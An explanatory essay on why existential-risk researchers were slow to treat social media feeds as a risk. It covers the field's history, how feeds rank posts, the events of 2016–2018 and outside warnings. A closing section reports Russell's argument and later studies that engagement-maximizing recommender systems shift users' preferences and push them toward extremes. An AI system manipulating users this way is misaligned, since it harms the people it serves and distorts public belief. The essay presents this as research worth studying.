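# How existential-risk researchers came late to the political and epistemic effects of social media

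## What existential-risk researchers study, and how social media feeds work

Existential-risk research is a small field, part academic and part philanthropic, that studies threats to humanity's survival and long-term future. Since about 2000, its members have written about nuclear war, engineered pandemics, badly designed artificial intelligence and other dangers, mostly technological. After the British referendum on leaving the European Union and the American presidential election, both in 2016, the technology that most alarmed politicians and journalists was the social media feed. Existential-risk researchers had published almost nothing about it. Some critics have since asked why people whose job is to foresee technological dangers missed this one. Others reply that feeds were never among the dangers the field should study. The disagreement depends partly on what the field counts as its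 subject and partly on what a feed does to the posts that pass through it.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). He reserved the term "existential risk" for dangers that are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition matters here because it includes catastrophes that kill nobody, such as humanity living on for a million years in a crippled condition from which it can never recover.

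The word "permanently" also excludes a great deal. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as "endurable" risks, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He included worldwide eras of stifling culture or religion too, provided they ended.

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, dates the field's beginning to that paper. Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) divided existential risks into four classes. Humanity might go extinct. It might survive but stagnate permanently, for example under a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. It might reach "technological maturity", close to the greatest possible control over nature, but in an irreparably flawed form. Or it might reach maturity in good condition and ruin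 its prospects afterwards. He observed that most discussion until then had dealt only with extinction.

His arithmetic shows why the field gives so much weight to whether a harm is permanent. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10<sup>16</sup> people will live lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of losing those lives by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. Anyone who accepts the calculation will tend to give low priority to harms from which humanity can recover.

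"Global catastrophic risk" is a broader term with no single precise definition, as the review *Extinction of the human species* notes, and the thresholds in use differ enormously. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the web companion to a 2008 book of essays, counts 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage as too little and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion as enough, but leaves the threshold between them open. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) set a much higher threshold, which ScienceAlert quoted as the death of about a tenth of the world's population, then roughly 750 million people, or a comparable impact. This report uses the higher threshold.

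### The organizations

The oldest organization in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. MIRI dates its founding to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human machines. (Beard and Torres give the founding date as 2005.) The institute later turned to the dangers of such machines. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024, after the university's philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

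Seth Baum, a risk scholar, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute with colleagues in 2011. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. They announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a 2013 progress report. The Future of Life Institute, an American group best known for its open letters on artificial intelligence, dates from 2014.

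Much of the field's money has come from Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Existential-risk research was a very small field before 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) counted seven organizations that worked on such risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The two largest, the Oxford institute and MIRI, each spent about $1.1 million.

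Two overlapping communities supply many of these organizations' staff and readers. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to try to work out where money or effort does the most good. Rationalists gathered around blogs about sound reasoning, such as Overcoming Bias, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. Both groups argue at length on public forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so a search for what the field said has to cover these forums as well as journal articles.

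### Risk factors and the ranking of problems

Early researchers in the field organized their work by cause. They listed the possible triggers of a disaster, traced the chain from each trigger to the catastrophe, and looked for a place to cut it. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach". *Existential Risk* (2017), an overview from the Oxford policy group Global Priorities Project, has headings typical of this approach: nuclear war, extreme climate change and geoengineering, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, global totalitarianism, natural processes and "unknown unknowns".

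A risk factor does not fit easily into a list of that kind. As in medicine, where high blood pressure is a risk factor for strokes, it is a condition that makes catastrophes more likely or harder to survive without being a catastrophe itself. The Global Priorities Project came close to the idea when it warned that even disasters that people recover from might leave society less resilient to the next one.

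The standard example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, report an estimate by Ord, an Oxford philosopher, that such wars add more than one percentage point to existential risk over the coming century. That is more than he assigns to asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural dangers together. A great-power war could raise the risk without killing everyone, because it could lead to the use or invention of worse weapons. If social media belongs in the field at all, it most plausibly belongs as a risk factor. A feed that left a country unable to agree on how to respond to a pandemic would be one, even though nobody expects a feed to exterminate humanity on its own.

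Researchers and funders then have to choose among problems. Effective altruists do so with three tests, which Coefficient Giving (2025) describes. Scale, which the organization calls importance, is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and an extra dollar achieves more when that amount is small. Tractability is how much progress further funding can produce.

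Lead poisoning, the organization's own example, does well on all three. It accounts for around a million deaths a year, and before 2024 philanthropists gave only $10–15 million a year to address it. It can also be reduced. After a study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority stepped in, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 percent.

Effective altruists often write the tests as three ratios whose product is the good that one more dollar does:

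good done / share of problem solved × share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources × percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

The three ratios are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness can outweigh the other two, because an extra $1 million enlarges a $10 million effort by 10 percent but a $1 billion effort by only 0.1 percent. According to Beard and Torres, many in the field came to put the control of superintelligent machines ahead of nuclear security and climate change because far fewer people were working on it, without necessarily thinking it the most likely disaster. A problem also ranks lower on this test if journalists, governments and large companies have already taken it up.

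### How a feed algorithm works

A feed algorithm is the software that chooses and orders what each user sees on a platform. It is a kind of recommender system, like the programs that suggest films and purchases. By 2016, Facebook had ranked its feed for years. Twitter and Instagram, which had mostly shown posts in chronological order, moved to ranked feeds that year.

When someone opens a social media app, the software first gathers recent posts from friends and followed accounts as candidates, often along with strangers' posts that similar users have liked. Twitter, which published much of its ranking code in 2023, said it selected about 1,500 candidates for each request from hundreds of millions of posts.

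Next, a statistical model trained on records of past behavior estimates how this user would react to each candidate. It gives a probability for each reaction the company tracks, such as a 10 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply.

The software then turns these probabilities into one number. It multiplies each by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

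The feed's software puts the posts with the highest scores at the top, usually with some adjustments, such as a rule against showing the same author many times in a row. Twitter released its scoring weights in 2023. It multiplied the likelihood that the user would like a post by 0.5, and used weights of 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and minus 369 for a report.

An example with three posts and invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose the model predicts the following for one user.

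| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a long read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| A newspaper report on the city budget | 5% | 1% | 25% |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Three choices of weights give three different winners.

| Weights for like, reply, long read | Photo | Budget report | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | **0.37** | 0.31 | 0.28 |
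| 1, 20, 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | **1.80** |
| 1, 1, 5 | 0.57 | **1.31** | 0.68 |

The user and the posts are the same in every row. With the other two weights held at 1, the insult ranks above the photo once a reply counts for more than two and a half likes. The order hardly matters with three posts, because the user will scroll past all of them in seconds. But when there are 1,500 candidates and the user looks at thirty, the weights determine which posts the user sees.

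The user's response then becomes new data. A reply that calls the insult a disgrace is still recorded as a reply, and a model retrained on that record will predict more replies to similar posts. A post that nobody saw leaves no such record. Authors adapt too, since a politician or publisher who sees one kind of post reach more people has a reason to write more posts like it.

Company staff adjust the weights by experiment. They give one group of users a new formula, leave another group on the old one, and compare the two on whatever measure the company cares about. When that measure is clicks, viewing time, replies or similar activity, the practice is called engagement optimization. A platform can also ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, predict the answer for everyone else, and add that prediction to the score. The procedure doesn't require anyone to prefer angry or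 false posts. Researchers have to measure whether such posts do better under a given formula, and whether seeing them changes what people believe.

### How feeds became a political issue, 2016 to 2018

On 23 June 2016 Britain voted by 52 percent to 48 to leave the European Union. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, had spent most of its advertising money on targeted online ads. On 8 November Donald Trump won the American presidency, and newspapers immediately began asking whether invented news stories on Facebook had helped him. Two days after the election Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called this "a pretty crazy idea", a remark he later said he regretted.

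In January 2017 American intelligence agencies reported that Russia had run an influence operation (an organized, mostly hidden effort to shift opinion) aimed at the 2016 election. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed online as Americans, did part of the work. That September, Facebook disclosed that accounts probably run from Russia had bought about $100,000 of ads. In October it told Congress that the agency's unpaid posts might have reached as many as 126 million people over two years. In February 2018 an American prosecutor charged the company, twelve people who had worked for it, and others.

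The Cambridge Analytica story broke on 17 March 2018. The firm, a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained the Facebook data of up to 87 million people, most of whom had not consented. A personality quiz had collected data on the friends of everyone who took it. The affair was the main reason Zuckerberg testified before Congress that April, but it concerned privacy and targeted advertising and had little to do with how Facebook ranked posts.

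Facebook faced a more serious accusation in Myanmar, where from August 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The expulsions came amid mass killing and years of hateful posts about the Rohingya on Facebook, which was effectively the internet for many people in the country. The head of a United Nations fact-finding mission said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". Facebook removed the army's commander-in-chief from the platform that August, and in November it admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its service to incite violence.

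## What the field published about social media up to 2017

Existential-risk researchers published five surveys of the gravest dangers between 2002 and January 2017. None has a heading for social media, misinformation, polarization or the manipulation of public opinion. The missing headings are weak evidence by themselves, because a subject can come up in a chapter about something else, and nobody writing in 2002 could have discussed Facebook. The later surveys are more informative, especially where they come close to the subject and then move on.

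### The surveys of 2002 and 2008

Bostrom's 2002 paper, which gave the field its definition of existential risk, lists about twenty risks in four groups. "Bangs" are sudden disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential. In a "shriek", a narrow and undesirable form of advanced civilization wins out, and a "whimper" is a slow loss of the things people value. Mass belief appears only in a scenario where a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and then uses surveillance or mind control to stay in power for good. The paper came out two years before Facebook, so it is weak evidence about the field's foresight on social media, but it does show that the field's subject included political disasters from the start.

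*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a Future of Humanity Institute book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, came out in 2008, two years after Facebook introduced its News Feed. Its cover lists risks including asteroid impacts, gamma-ray bursts, nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and social collapse. The index has entries for the Norse Ragnarok and the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994, but none for the internet, social media, propaganda, misinformation or polarization.

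Several contributors nevertheless wrote about related subjects. In the foreword, Martin Rees worried that scientific training can coexist with fanaticism, and asked whether the "global village" could cope with its "village idiots". He was concerned with what one such person might do with a pathogen or a computer virus, rather than with what large numbers of people might come to believe. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on the mental errors that distort people's judgment of global risks, including confirmation bias and motivated skepticism, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. He treated these as faults in individual minds that a careful analyst could learn to correct.

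Bryan Caplan, the George Mason University economist who wrote the chapter on totalitarianism, came closest. Most of his research concerned voters' mistaken beliefs. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not shrink, and 25 percent if only one country was left. The technologies the index lists under this threat are all tools for a regime already in power: brain scans, genetic engineering, life extension, psychiatric drugs and surveillance. Caplan also named radical ideologies as a risk factor, writing that totalitarianism becomes more likely whenever large movements accept that only great sacrifices can avert some grave danger. He spent a few sentences on this and did not discuss how such movements win followers.

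His remedy still depended on public persuasion. Caplan wanted historians to publicize the crimes of Lenin, Stalin and Mao as thoroughly as they had publicized Hitler's, though he conceded that people might not listen. He also argued against taking political disasters less seriously just because nobody can estimate their odds as precisely as those of an asteroid strike. That lack of precision would come up again as an objection over social media. His perspective was a minority one in the book. While writing the chapter, he remarked on the economics site Econlib (2005) that most of the other contributors were natural scientists.

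### The surveys of 2015 and 2016

By 2015 Facebook had well over a billion users, so social media was already large enough for a survey of global dangers to consider. That February, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) set out to list every danger whose worst outcome was, for practical purposes, infinitely bad. Dennis Pamlin worked for the Global Challenges Foundation, chaired by the financier László Szombatfalvy, and Stuart Armstrong was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute.

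They sorted the twelve risks as follows.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Current | Extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic, global system collapse |
| From outside human control | Major asteroid impact, super-volcano |
| Emerging | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, unknown consequences |
| Global policy | Future bad global governance |

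Pamlin and Armstrong explained why they left some risks out. They excluded dangers of limited impact, such as tsunamis and chemical pollution; nearby gamma-ray bursts, because nobody could do anything about them; and population growth, because they already covered its effects under climate change and ecological catastrophe. They would probably have left out social media for the same reason as population growth, treating it as a contributor to bad governance or to the collapse of the global system.

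That would have been a defensible decision, but Pamlin and Armstrong also covered what this report calls risk factors. A separate chapter discusses underlying trends that could worsen several risks at once, under the headings of poverty, population growth, technological development and demographic change. Technological development is broad enough to include almost anything, but the way people learn about the world did not get its own heading. The high bar for a catastrophe therefore does not fully explain the omission.

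Cotton-Barratt and colleagues produced the next survey in 2016 to show how the risks relate to one another and who should act on them. Gizmodo listed the risks they covered: nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, runaway climate change, geoengineering gone wrong and artificial intelligence, followed by asteroids and supervolcanoes as less likely but very destructive events. The survey's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, which a social media feed could hardly cause by itself.

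The headings in the Global Challenges Foundation's yearly surveys changed little after the votes of 2016. The 2017 edition, summarized in PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017), covered climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes, with closing articles on subjects such as climate tipping points and nuclear war. The foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018) has ten risk headings, including solar geoengineering, artificial intelligence and "unknown risks", but none on information or public opinion.

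### The 2017 report on diplomacy and governance

*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, from the Global Priorities Project, is the best test case because it dealt with what governments should do and its authors consulted more than 50 researchers and policymakers. The file is dated 23 January 2017, eleven weeks after Trump's election and less than three weeks after American intelligence agencies published their findings on Russian interference. The words "social media", "misinformation" and "polarization" do not appear in its 33 pages. "Manipulation" appears once, in a quotation about engineering the planet's climate.

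The report's omission of social media is less serious than its publication date suggests. Its notes cite emails from July 2016 and refer to a review conference on biological weapons, held that November, as still to come, so the authors had evidently written most of the text before the American election. The report is therefore evidence of what a well-connected group of experts thought deserved governments' attention in the months before the election, but it can't show how the field reacted to the events of 2016.

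The Global Priorities Project also described its method in unusual detail. The authors collected 107 proposals from their own brainstorming, a workshop in Oxford in February 2016, and a working session that June between the Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They removed duplicates and ideas that were too vague, too specific or of no concern to the international community. Each author then scored the remaining proposals on how hard they would be to carry out, how much good they would do, and how many resources were already going into them, which amounts to the neglectedness test.

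The authors kept the fifteen highest-scoring proposals and added two more to represent types that would otherwise have been left out. After closer study, they cut these seventeen to six and then to three: rules for research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and a campaign to draw governments' attention to existential risk.

A box in the report describes eight of the discarded ideas, including stockpiles of essential goods, a catalog of the knowledge survivors would need to rebuild, support for whistleblowers, a forecasting body, and an agreement among scientific publishers to withhold dangerous findings. Information appears in the box only as something to store, predict or keep secret. A fuller table in the appendix contains one proposal that comes a little closer to social media, a study of how technologies such as blockchain and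 lie detection might change diplomacy. The authors merged it into a general call for more research funding, then dropped that call after feedback from a workshop.

The appendix gives details only for the shortlist, so an idea about online information could have been among the roughly ninety eliminated in the first cut. The group thought it very likely that people with a different perspective would have produced a different set. Still, if anyone did propose something on feeds or propaganda, it did not score well enough to make the shortlist.

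The report's four reasons why governments neglect existential risks are more revealing than the shortlist. Safety from such risks is a global public good, so each country has an incentive to let others pay for it. Most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote. Many of the dangers are new, and no institutions exist to handle them. Finally, people judge large risks badly. In one experiment the report cited, three groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and their answers averaged $80, $78 and $88.

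All four reasons concern incentives, institutions and the limits of the mind, rather than what people are told. Yet the paper's model for success was climate change. It noted that experts had recognized a serious risk in the 1950s, but that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was founded only in 1988. It did not discuss the organized campaigns that spread doubt about climate science after 1988. Discussing them would have led directly to the question of how a society's sources of information affect its ability to deal with danger.

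The report also has a section on "unknown unknowns", which recommends that governments scan the horizon for new technologies. Social media feeds don't belong there either, because by 2016 people outside the field had been writing about them for years.

### Warnings from outside the field

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised a version of the problem in *Republic.com* in 2001. He feared that citizens who could choose all their own news would stop seeing opposing views and drift toward extremes. Social media feeds later changed the argument because software did much of the choosing.

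Two books brought the newer version to a wide readership in 2011. In *The Net Delusion*, the writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the belief, common among American officials after the Iranian protests of 2009, that the internet naturally favors democracy. He argued that authoritarian governments were learning to use it too. They could identify dissidents from their online friendships, pay people to post favorable comments, and let entertainment distract everyone else. Eli Pariser, an American activist, began *The Filter Bubble* by describing how his conservative friends' posts had disappeared from his Facebook feed. He was on the left but had deliberately kept these friends. Facebook's software had registered that he clicked more often on links from his liberal friends. Pariser feared that such personalization would leave citizens without a common set of facts, and with no way to see what the software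 had removed.

In January 2013 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, published *Global Risks 2013*, a survey of the kind that existential-risk researchers wrote. More than 1,000 experts rated 50 risks by likelihood and impact over the next ten years, and one of those risks was "massive digital misinformation". A separate chapter described "digital wildfires", false reports that spread online and do harm before anyone can correct them. In one example from 2012, someone posing on Twitter as Russia's interior minister announced that the Syrian president had been killed or injured, and the price of oil rose by more than a dollar before traders learned the truth.

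The Forum's chapter said that open networks often correct themselves. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Twitter users quickly exposed a false report that the floor of the New York Stock Exchange was under water. The chapter warned that the worst trouble would come in moments of high tension, and among like-minded people who would resist a correction. The warning was moderate. The experts did not rank misinformation among the top five risks for either likelihood or impact, which included financial collapse and water shortages. The chapter was also more about sudden rumors than slow changes in what a population believes.

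Existential-risk researchers knew of the Forum's surveys. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 book has several index entries for them, and Pamlin and Armstrong held their workshops in January 2014, a year after the Forum published its chapter on digital wildfires.

Facebook's researchers supplied the most direct evidence that a platform could change what its users did. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) reported a trial run on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a notice at the top of their feeds with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and the faces of up to six friends who had pressed it. About 600,000 others saw the notice without the faces, and another 600,000 saw no notice.

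The researchers then checked public voting records for about six million of these people. Users who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than users who saw nothing. The notice without faces made no difference. The researchers estimated a total of about 340,000 extra votes after scaling up the results and including the effect on friends of friends. Even a small effect could matter in a close election like that of 2000, when George W. Bush won the presidency by 537 votes in Florida.

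The notice favored no party, but the law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in *The New Republic* in 2014 that a company able to predict its users' politics could show such a notice only to supporters of the candidate it preferred. Nobody outside the company would know.

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported an experiment that used Facebook's feed algorithm to change what 689,003 users saw for one week in January 2012. The researchers withheld some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the opposite happened in the other group. The largest effect was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, far too small to notice in any one person. Most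 of the public anger was about Facebook's failure to ask users' permission. For anyone interested in risk, it mattered more that a few engineers could run such a test on several hundred thousand people without their knowledge.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci combined these points in *Engineering the Public*, published in July 2014. Political campaigns had long divided voters into broad groups such as suburban parents. Tufekci argued that they could now model each voter separately from online data, test messages on small samples in real time, and deliver the most effective ones where opponents and journalists would not see them. She argued that this would shift power to whoever held the data and controlled the platforms. She was writing mainly about methods that Barack Obama's campaigns had pioneered. Many commentators noticed these methods only two years later, in Donald Trump's campaign.

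A year later the journalist Adrian Chen described the Internet Research Agency at length in *The New York Times Magazine*. He linked it to an elaborate hoax in September 2014, in which dozens of accounts reported a fictitious explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana. His article appeared seventeen months before the 2016 US presidential election, which made the company famous.

These writers described different dangers. Morozov was concerned with governments, Tufekci with campaigns and platforms, and Pariser with a problem that could arise without anyone meaning harm. None of them predicted the events of 2016 as a whole, and none claimed that humanity's survival was at stake. But together they had covered most of what politicians would argue about in 2017, and some of it was already a research topic. *The spreading of misinformation online* (Del Vicario et al., 2016) traced how conspiracy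 theories and science news spread among Facebook users, and cited the World Economic Forum's warning as a reason to study the subject.

### Partial exceptions

A few people in and around the field wrote about harmful information before 2017. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom classified the ways that spreading information can do harm, from recipes for weapons to ideas that become dangerous in combination with others. But he defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from *true* information. That definition fit the field's concern about published virus genomes but excluded false information, leaving others to study it.

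A group at the Cambridge centre worked on including social failures in the study of catastrophe. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, which they presented at a conference in 2016, sorts risks by the critical systems a disaster would damage, the mechanism by which it would spread around the world, and the failures that would stop people from preventing or containing it. A public that no longer trusted its health authorities would fit easily in the third category. The framework gave researchers a way to classify such problems, though the paper did not study social media.

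The most insightful exception was "The Toxoplasma of Rage", a blog post from December 2014 by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many readers among rationalists and effective altruists. He wanted to explain why the stories people argue about most are so often the ones least suited to persuade anyone.

He began with the animal-rights group PETA, which had offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat. The offer disgusted many people, including some who cared about animals, but got PETA into the news. Groups that made the same case politely got no attention. Campaigners therefore face a trade-off. A claim that nearly everyone accepts does not spread because it starts no argument, and the divisive claims that do spread make enemies for the cause.

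Alexander also offered an explanation based on loyalty. Anyone will condemn an obvious injustice, so doing so is weak evidence of which side a person is on. Defending a doubtful case takes more commitment and is therefore a better sign of membership. He thought this helped to explain why the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson had become a bigger national controversy than that of Eric Garner in New York. Witnesses disagreed about the facts of Brown's death, while Garner's was on video and many conservatives also condemned it.

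The title refers to a parasite that breeds in cats, passes into rats, and makes the infected rats less afraid of cats, which helps it get back into a cat. Alexander suggested that some ideas spread in a similar way between two hostile camps. One side posts something outrageous, the other side shares it to denounce it, and the denunciation outrages the first side. The blogging site Tumblr made this almost automatic, because users normally had to republish a post to all their followers in order to answer it.

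This mechanism works without ranking software, but it explains why a feed algorithm tuned for replies has so many provocative posts to promote. Alexander had explained the human part of the problem nearly two years before the 2016 election, to an audience that included many people in the field.

The essay's form partly explains why it led to no research program. Alexander gave examples instead of measurements and proposed no remedy that anyone could test or fund. He was writing about activism and the press, and did not suggest that humanity's future depended on the outcome. In "Meditations on Moloch", from July 2014, he had set out a wider theory, describing many situations in which competition drives everyone toward a result that nobody wants. He hoped that a superintelligent machine with good values would provide an escape. A reader who accepted that argument had a reason to work on artificial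 intelligence and to regard online rage as one more symptom of the same problem.

### How late the field was

How late the field was depends on the comparison, but it was roughly a year behind the general public. Most politicians and newspapers took up the subject only after November 2016. The field's first major report to deal with online persuasion at length, a 2018 study of malicious uses of AI, appeared about fifteen months later.

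It was much further behind the people who had studied the internet closely. The gap also varies with the part of the problem.

| Part of the problem | Outside warning | Major report from the field | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments manipulating opinion online | Morozov, January 2011 | February 2018 | 7 years |
| False reports spreading on social media | World Economic Forum, January 2013 | February 2018 | 5 years |
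| Personalized feeds dividing the public | Pariser, May 2011 | October 2020 | 9 years |

The last date is that of a Cambridge report on epistemic security, meaning a society's ability to protect the processes that give it reliable information. The order of the rows suggests that existential-risk researchers first studied deliberate manipulation, through their existing interest in artificial intelligence, and took longest to address harms that nobody intends.

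The table shows when people raised a question, not when anyone answered it. Before 2016 there was no good evidence that feeds had changed the result of an election or made a country more divided. Pariser's book rested largely on anecdotes, and the effects in Facebook's experiments were small. An existential-risk researcher who read all of this in 2014 could reasonably have decided that the subject did not belong among the gravest dangers. But the surveys contain no sign that anyone considered the question and decided that.

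## The view that the field missed a serious risk

The people who think existential-risk researchers overlooked social media have mostly written to persuade the field to start working on its feeds. Some regard a feed algorithm as an early case of a problem that AI-safety researchers had warned about for years, in which a powerful system is built to pursue the wrong goal. Others call feeds a risk factor, because a misinformed and divided public will handle a pandemic or an international crisis badly. A third group makes the stronger claim that feeds could do lasting damage to civilization even without another disaster. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

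### A powerful optimizer with the wrong goal

Long before social media feeds became a political issue, AI-safety researchers commonly worried that engineers would give a capable machine a measurable target that left out something people care about, and that the machine would sacrifice it to achieve the target. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine built to make paperclips that turns the planet into paperclips. Under his "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a trivial purpose does not make a powerful system safe.

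Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, applied this worry to social media feeds in *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019. He pointed out that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks can do so by showing people what they already like, but also by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He suggested that users with extreme political views are more predictable. An algorithm that learns by trial and error could therefore push users toward the extremes, even though nobody asked it to and it has no concept of politics. Russell listed the revival of fascism among the consequences, and possibly the end of the European Union and NATO. He then asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

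His mechanism works only if the software maximizes total clicks over time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a moderate user clicks on 10 percent of the ordinary posts she sees and 8 percent of the inflammatory ones, but after twenty inflammatory posts she becomes a partisan who clicks on 20 percent of them. Over a hundred posts, a feed of ordinary posts would collect 10 clicks. A feed of inflammatory posts would collect 1.6 clicks from the first twenty and 16 from the other eighty, or 17.6 in total. Software that maximizes total clicks would therefore show her inflammatory posts and make her a partisan, while software that maximizes only the next click would keep showing her ordinary posts, because she starts out more likely to click on those.

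Russell's argument is weakest here. Most feeds in 2019 scored each post by the user's likely immediate reactions, as in the formula given earlier, and did not plan how to change a user over months. Such feeds could still drift toward partisan posts, since a user who becomes more partisan for some other reason will see more of them, but that is a weaker claim than Russell's. Russell also offered no measurements showing that partisans are more predictable or that any real feed had moved people in this way.

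Russell later studied this mechanism with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, using simulated users. They reported in 2022 that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over a long period have an incentive to shift users' preferences toward whatever is easier to satisfy, and that designers could estimate such shifts in advance and penalize them. A 2024 paper by Russell and others extended the concern to AI systems in general, because standard training methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed and can therefore reward a system for changing them. The theoretical point is well supported, but Russell's 2019 claims about political consequences still depend on evidence about real platforms.

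The most detailed attempt to rank feeds among the world's problems was *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay that Vendrov and Nixon posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2019, five months before Russell's book. They proposed the subject as one of the best available to effective altruists with technical skills. They opened by quoting a complaint from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, that people discuss when technology will surpass human abilities but overlook the much earlier point when it exceeds human vulnerabilities.

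They used "aligned" to mean that a system serves what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. In one of their examples, a user would get a monthly summary of how she had divided her time among politics, sports, entertainment and education. She could then set the division she preferred, and the software would steer toward it. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommendations replied that he did not know how anyone would measure this kind of alignment. People clearly prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, but when a subscriber asks for uplifting documentaries and watches crime shows, it is hard to say which choice reflects what she wants.

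Vendrov and Nixon thought companies had left the problem unsolved because the research was too risky for any one of them to pay for, but that all would adopt a method once somebody had proved it profitable. On that model, better recommender systems would come anyway, and outsiders could only make them arrive sooner. Their middle estimate was that a new research field of 10 to 30 people, working for three to five years, would make them arrive three years sooner. They thought there was about a 30 percent chance that the model was wrong in a way that badly undermined their analysis.

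They then applied the three tests. For scale, they estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations could improve that time by 1 percent, going without them would lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. For neglectedness, they guessed that fewer than 100 people in the world worked full time on aligning these systems with users' interests rather than raising engagement. For tractability, they thought another hundred people could solve much of the problem within a few years.

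Vendrov and Nixon also argued that work on aligning recommender systems would indirectly help align future AI systems, because both pose some of the same technical problems, such as learning what people value from imperfect feedback and withstanding attack by skilled opponents. Intelligence agencies already tried to manipulate Facebook and Twitter, so no laboratory could offer a more realistic test of robustness. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommender systems would solve 1 to 10 percent of the problem of aligning a machine with human-level general intelligence.

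They converted these figures into the scoring system of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organization. The scale is logarithmic, so two extra points mean a problem is about ten times as pressing.

| Reason to work on recommender systems | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To improve users' lives directly | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| To help make advanced AI safe | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

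On the same scale, 80,000 Hours gave climate change 20 points and the risks of artificial intelligence 27. The direct harm of feeds scored four to seven points below AI, making it 100 to about 3,000 times less pressing. Feeds ranked near the top of the list only because of what researchers might learn from them. Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything, and the pair thought the figure of a million healthy years could be a hundred times too high or too low.

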